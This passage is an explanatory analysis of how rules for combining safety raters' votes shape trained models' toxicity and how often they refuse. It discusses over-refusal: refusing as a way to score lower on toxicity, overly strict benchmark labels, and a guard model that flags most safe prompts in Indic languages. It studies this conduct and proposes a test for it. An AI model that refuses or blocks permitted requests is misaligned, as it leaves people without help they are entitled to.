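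The single-rater version is a useful check on their explanation. Its raters were chosen at random, so it contains minority views in about the same proportion as the full set. But it reduced toxicity much less, which suggests that preserving those views was not enough and that the number of ratings mattered too.

Comparing majority voting with averaging is fairer because both produce one label per item. Their training sets should be similar in size, though not necessarily identical, since two responses with the same label cannot form a pair with a winner. Averaging still reduced toxicity by 0.071 more than majority voting did.

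In this study, "majority vote" meant the grade chosen by the most raters on a five-grade scale, with ties broken at random. When an item's two raters disagreed, or its three raters gave three different grades, the label was one rater's grade, chosen at random. If three raters each picked a grade at random, all three would differ 48 percent of the time. Real ratings cluster more than that, but ties were probably still common. This would explain why majority voting did only slightly better than keeping one rater's grade.

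Suppose three raters are asked whether a response is toxic and answer "strongly disagree" (1), "disagree" (2) and "strongly agree" (5). The average is 2.67, which rounds to 3, or neutral. The study's majority vote would pick 1, 2 or 5 at random. A majority vote on a simple safe-or-unsafe question would always produce "safe", by two votes to one. The experiment therefore shows that averaging five-point grades can work better than a noisy form of majority voting. It is weaker evidence against the majority rule that most safety datasets use.

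Ali and colleagues also tested coarser scales while keeping individual ratings separate. The original scale reduced toxicity by 0.242. Merging the grades into three reduced it by 0.225, and using only two grades and dropping neutral ratings reduced it by 0.198. Going down to two grades therefore weakened this effect less than replacing all the ratings with one majority label per item, although dropping the neutral ratings also made the dataset smaller.

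Part of the improvement had little to do with toxicity ratings. The researchers trained another set of models only on ratings of emotional awareness, meaning how well a response recognised and considered the user's feelings. Their reported differences imply that this reduced toxicity by about 0.146, the same as training on one toxicity rating per item. The comparison is uneven because the emotional-awareness models had all the available ratings for that quality, but it suggests that these models became less toxic when trained to prefer considerate responses of almost any kind.

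The training method also made a large difference. For models trained on both toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159. Group relative policy optimisation, which generates several responses to a prompt and rewards each one relative to the others, reduced it by only 0.020. The 0.139 gap between the two methods is larger than the 0.084 gap between keeping every rating and majority voting.

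### The rules that the experiment left out

Ali and colleagues did not test the any-flag or maximum-severity rules. A stricter rule could have reduced toxicity less, because DPO learns from differences between responses, and a strict rule can give the same label to a bad response and a worse one.

Suppose 70 percent of raters would flag one response and 40 percent would flag another, and a developer has three raters judge each. Under the majority rule, the labels correctly show the first response as worse 51 percent of the time. Under the any-flag rule, this falls to 21 percent, mainly because both responses are usually labeled unsafe. The any-flag rule would therefore produce fewer useful pairs from a dataset of mostly objectionable responses.

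This problem would be smaller if each pair included a refusal that almost nobody flagged, but the any-flag rule would then often favour the refusal. So the rule could weaken training on one set of responses and encourage refusals on another.

### Why lower toxicity does not measure refusals

A model can become less toxic by answering politely or by not answering. If a model's answers averaged 0.5 for toxicity and its refusals scored 0, refusing 48 percent of prompts would lower its average by 0.24, almost exactly the largest reduction in the study. GPT-4o-mini's scoring instructions covered the toxicity of a response but not whether the model had answered.

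The models probably did not improve mainly by refusing. The responses in the training data came from a model without safety filtering, so probably few of them were refusals. For example, one response to a question about why women are "such a pain" described women as intelligent and caring. Training on toxicity ratings also increased the share of emotionally aware responses by about 7 percentage points. A bare refusal would rarely count as emotionally aware, although a sympathetic one might. Ali and colleagues report this increase for the full set of ratings, not for each rule.

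The choice of models also makes the experiment a poor test of over-refusal. All seven were "uncensored" versions, which developers had altered to refuse less. One was an "abliterated" version of Qwen3-14B, whose internals had been edited to suppress refusals. A rule that made an ordinary chatbot noticeably more cautious might have little effect on such a model. The researchers also tested their models on 1,000 general-knowledge questions, but questions about mathematics and history rarely divide safety raters.

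### Harm that a majority vote can hide

A majority vote may label a response safe even when most members of a smaller group consider it unsafe. Oesterling and colleagues argue that majority voting on DICES can obscure differences in what demographic groups regard as harmful. Majority voting also treats all disagreement alike, whether a rater was careless or has a different view of harm.

Most DICES raters flagged the "lynching tree" reply, but a pool with a different racial make-up could have passed it. In DICES, 36 percent of White raters and 70 percent of Black raters flagged it. If those rates held in a pool that was 80 percent White and 20 percent Black, only 43 percent of raters would flag the reply, and a majority vote of five raters from that pool would label it unsafe 37 percent of the time.

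The any-flag rule would label the reply unsafe in 94 percent of those panels. It would do so just as often for a reply that 43 percent of each group flagged, because, like majority voting and vote shares, it doesn't depend on who flagged the reply. To find out whether one group sees harm that others miss, a developer has to keep the raters' identities or backgrounds with their votes.

Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant, in *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, studied several ways of combining safety annotations from demographically diverse raters. They found that the annotations contradicted one another and that existing methods of combining them did not remove the contradictions. Raters' labels varied with combinations of demographic traits, such as race together with gender, and combining the labels erased these differences.

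Yang and colleagues suggest using measures from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, to assess how much a label disadvantages minorities. One such measure scores each label by its support in the group that agrees with it least. For the "lynching tree" reply, "safe" matches the views of at most 30 percent of Black raters, while "unsafe" matches those of 36 percent of White raters. "Unsafe" would therefore score higher, whatever the racial make-up of the pool. The margin is too small to trust with only about two dozen people in each group, but the example shows how such a measure can overrule a majority without letting a single rater decide.

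Differences between groups can also carry over into trained models. In the study by Ali and colleagues, men's odds of giving a response a higher toxicity rating were 18 percent lower than women's. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on the same number of men's ratings. This difference is smaller than the one between keeping every rating and majority voting, but more convincing because the datasets were the same size. The study measured the models' toxicity and not their refusals, so it is unclear whether those trained on women's ratings also refused more.

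### Benchmark labels that lean towards harm

Other evidence suggests that safety labels can be too strict. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model that classifies prompts before they reach a chatbot. Its developer, Astroware AI, reviewed 1,420 cases from its English-language tests in which the guard's classification differed from the label. It compared each prompt with its constitution, a written policy on what the guard should block.

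The review judged 731 of the disagreements to be mistakes in the benchmark's labels, 648 to be errors by the guard, and 41 to be too ambiguous to settle. Most of the supposed labelling mistakes were safe prompts that the benchmark had called harmful. The review sided with the guard 77 percent of the time when the guard had passed a prompt that the benchmark called harmful, but only 3 percent of the time when the guard had flagged a prompt that the benchmark called safe. These percentages imply about 930 apparent misses and 490 apparent false alarms.

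The review reclassified prompts such as "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for world domination" as safe. Correcting such labels reduced the smaller guard's measured rate of missed harm from 9.5 to 3.1 percent. Its false-alarm rate fell less, from 4.3 to 3.2 percent, and mainly because the corrections increased the number of prompts labeled safe. *HaloGuard 1.0* therefore attributes 97 percent of the guard's false alarms to the guard itself rather than to the benchmarks.

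The developer was reviewing its own model against the constitution used to create the model's training data. It counted a prompt as mislabelled when the label conflicted with that constitution, even if the label was correct under the benchmark's own policy. If the constitution is more permissive than the benchmarks, the developer would excuse many missed harms and very few false alarms. The result is therefore good evidence that the benchmarks are stricter than the developer's policy, but weaker evidence that their annotators made mistakes. The paper also gives two different missed-harm rates for its larger guard, 7.7 and 9.6 percent, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

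*HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the strict labels to annotators who follow conservative definitions of harm and call borderline prompts harmful. It does not trace them to a rule for combining votes. If guidelines lead 60 percent of raters to flag a harmless joke, an ordinary majority vote among three raters will label it harmful 65 percent of the time.

The labels in two of the benchmarks could also be strict because AEGIS's "needs caution" items are counted as unsafe and each AEGIS2.0 prompt gets the label of its whole conversation.

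The individual votes could show which explanation is right. If most of the disputed prompts had received only one flag, a strict rule would be the likely cause. If nearly every rater had flagged them, the cause would be the raters' standards or their guidelines, and switching to majority voting would change little.

A guard can also flag too many safe prompts when its training labels involved no votes. Astroware AI generated its training prompts from the constitution, which determined whether each was harmful or harmless. The smaller guard flagged 68.5 percent of safe prompts in Indic languages, compared with 16.2 percent in a group of European and Semitic languages. The developer attributes the difference mainly to thin coverage of the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts in the Indic languages. A high rate of false alarms alone therefore does not show that a developer combined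 votes too strictly.

### The missing test of refusals

None of these studies, nor the earlier ones on reward models and guard models, trains language models on labels from different rules and then compares how often they refuse harmless borderline prompts. Someone may have run such a test, perhaps inside a company, but these experiments each cover only part of it:

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What they measured |
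|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | The rule for combining training ratings | Toxicity of the trained models' responses |
| Zhang and colleagues | Whether reward models learned from majority labels or every annotation | The scores that the reward models gave |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Whether ambiguous training items counted as safe or unsafe | A guard model's classifications |
| Han and Takahashi | The rule for scoring models after training | Refusals, according to each rule |
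| The Qwen Team | The reward used in training | Refusals, mostly of harmful prompts |

The link between the aggregation rule and over-refusal is therefore still inferred. Muhumuza and colleagues call for direct tests on reward models and on datasets such as DICES.

A direct test would convert one set of votes, for example from five raters per prompt, into any-flag labels, majority labels and vote shares. For each prompt, the researcher would pair an acceptable answer with a refusal and use the label to set which response the model should prefer, or how strongly. Every version would need the same prompts, number of pairs and number of training steps. The starting model should be an ordinary chatbot that sometimes refuses, and the researcher should repeat the training several times because results can vary from run to run.

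The most useful test prompts would be new ones that the developer's policy allows and that about 30 percent of raters would flag. With five raters, any-flag and majority labels differ most at roughly that rate. The researcher would need larger panels to measure the flag rates, since even 50 raters can estimate a rate of 30 percent only to within about 13 points. Reliably telling a refusal rate of 10 percent from one of 15 percent would take nearly 700 prompts per model, or probably fewer if all the models answered the same ones. The researcher would also need harmful prompts to check whether any extra refusals came with better protection.

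The any-flag rule would make refusal the preferred response in more training pairs, which could make a model more cautious about everything. To check, the researcher could train another model on the majority labels after switching randomly chosen "safe" labels to "unsafe" until refusal was preferred in as many pairs as under the any-flag rule. If the two models refused borderline prompts equally often, the any-flag model's extra refusals would probably come from the larger number of unsafe labels. If the any-flag model refused more borderline prompts than the other model, but no more of the prompts that nobody flags, it would have learned to refuse the kinds of request that divide raters.
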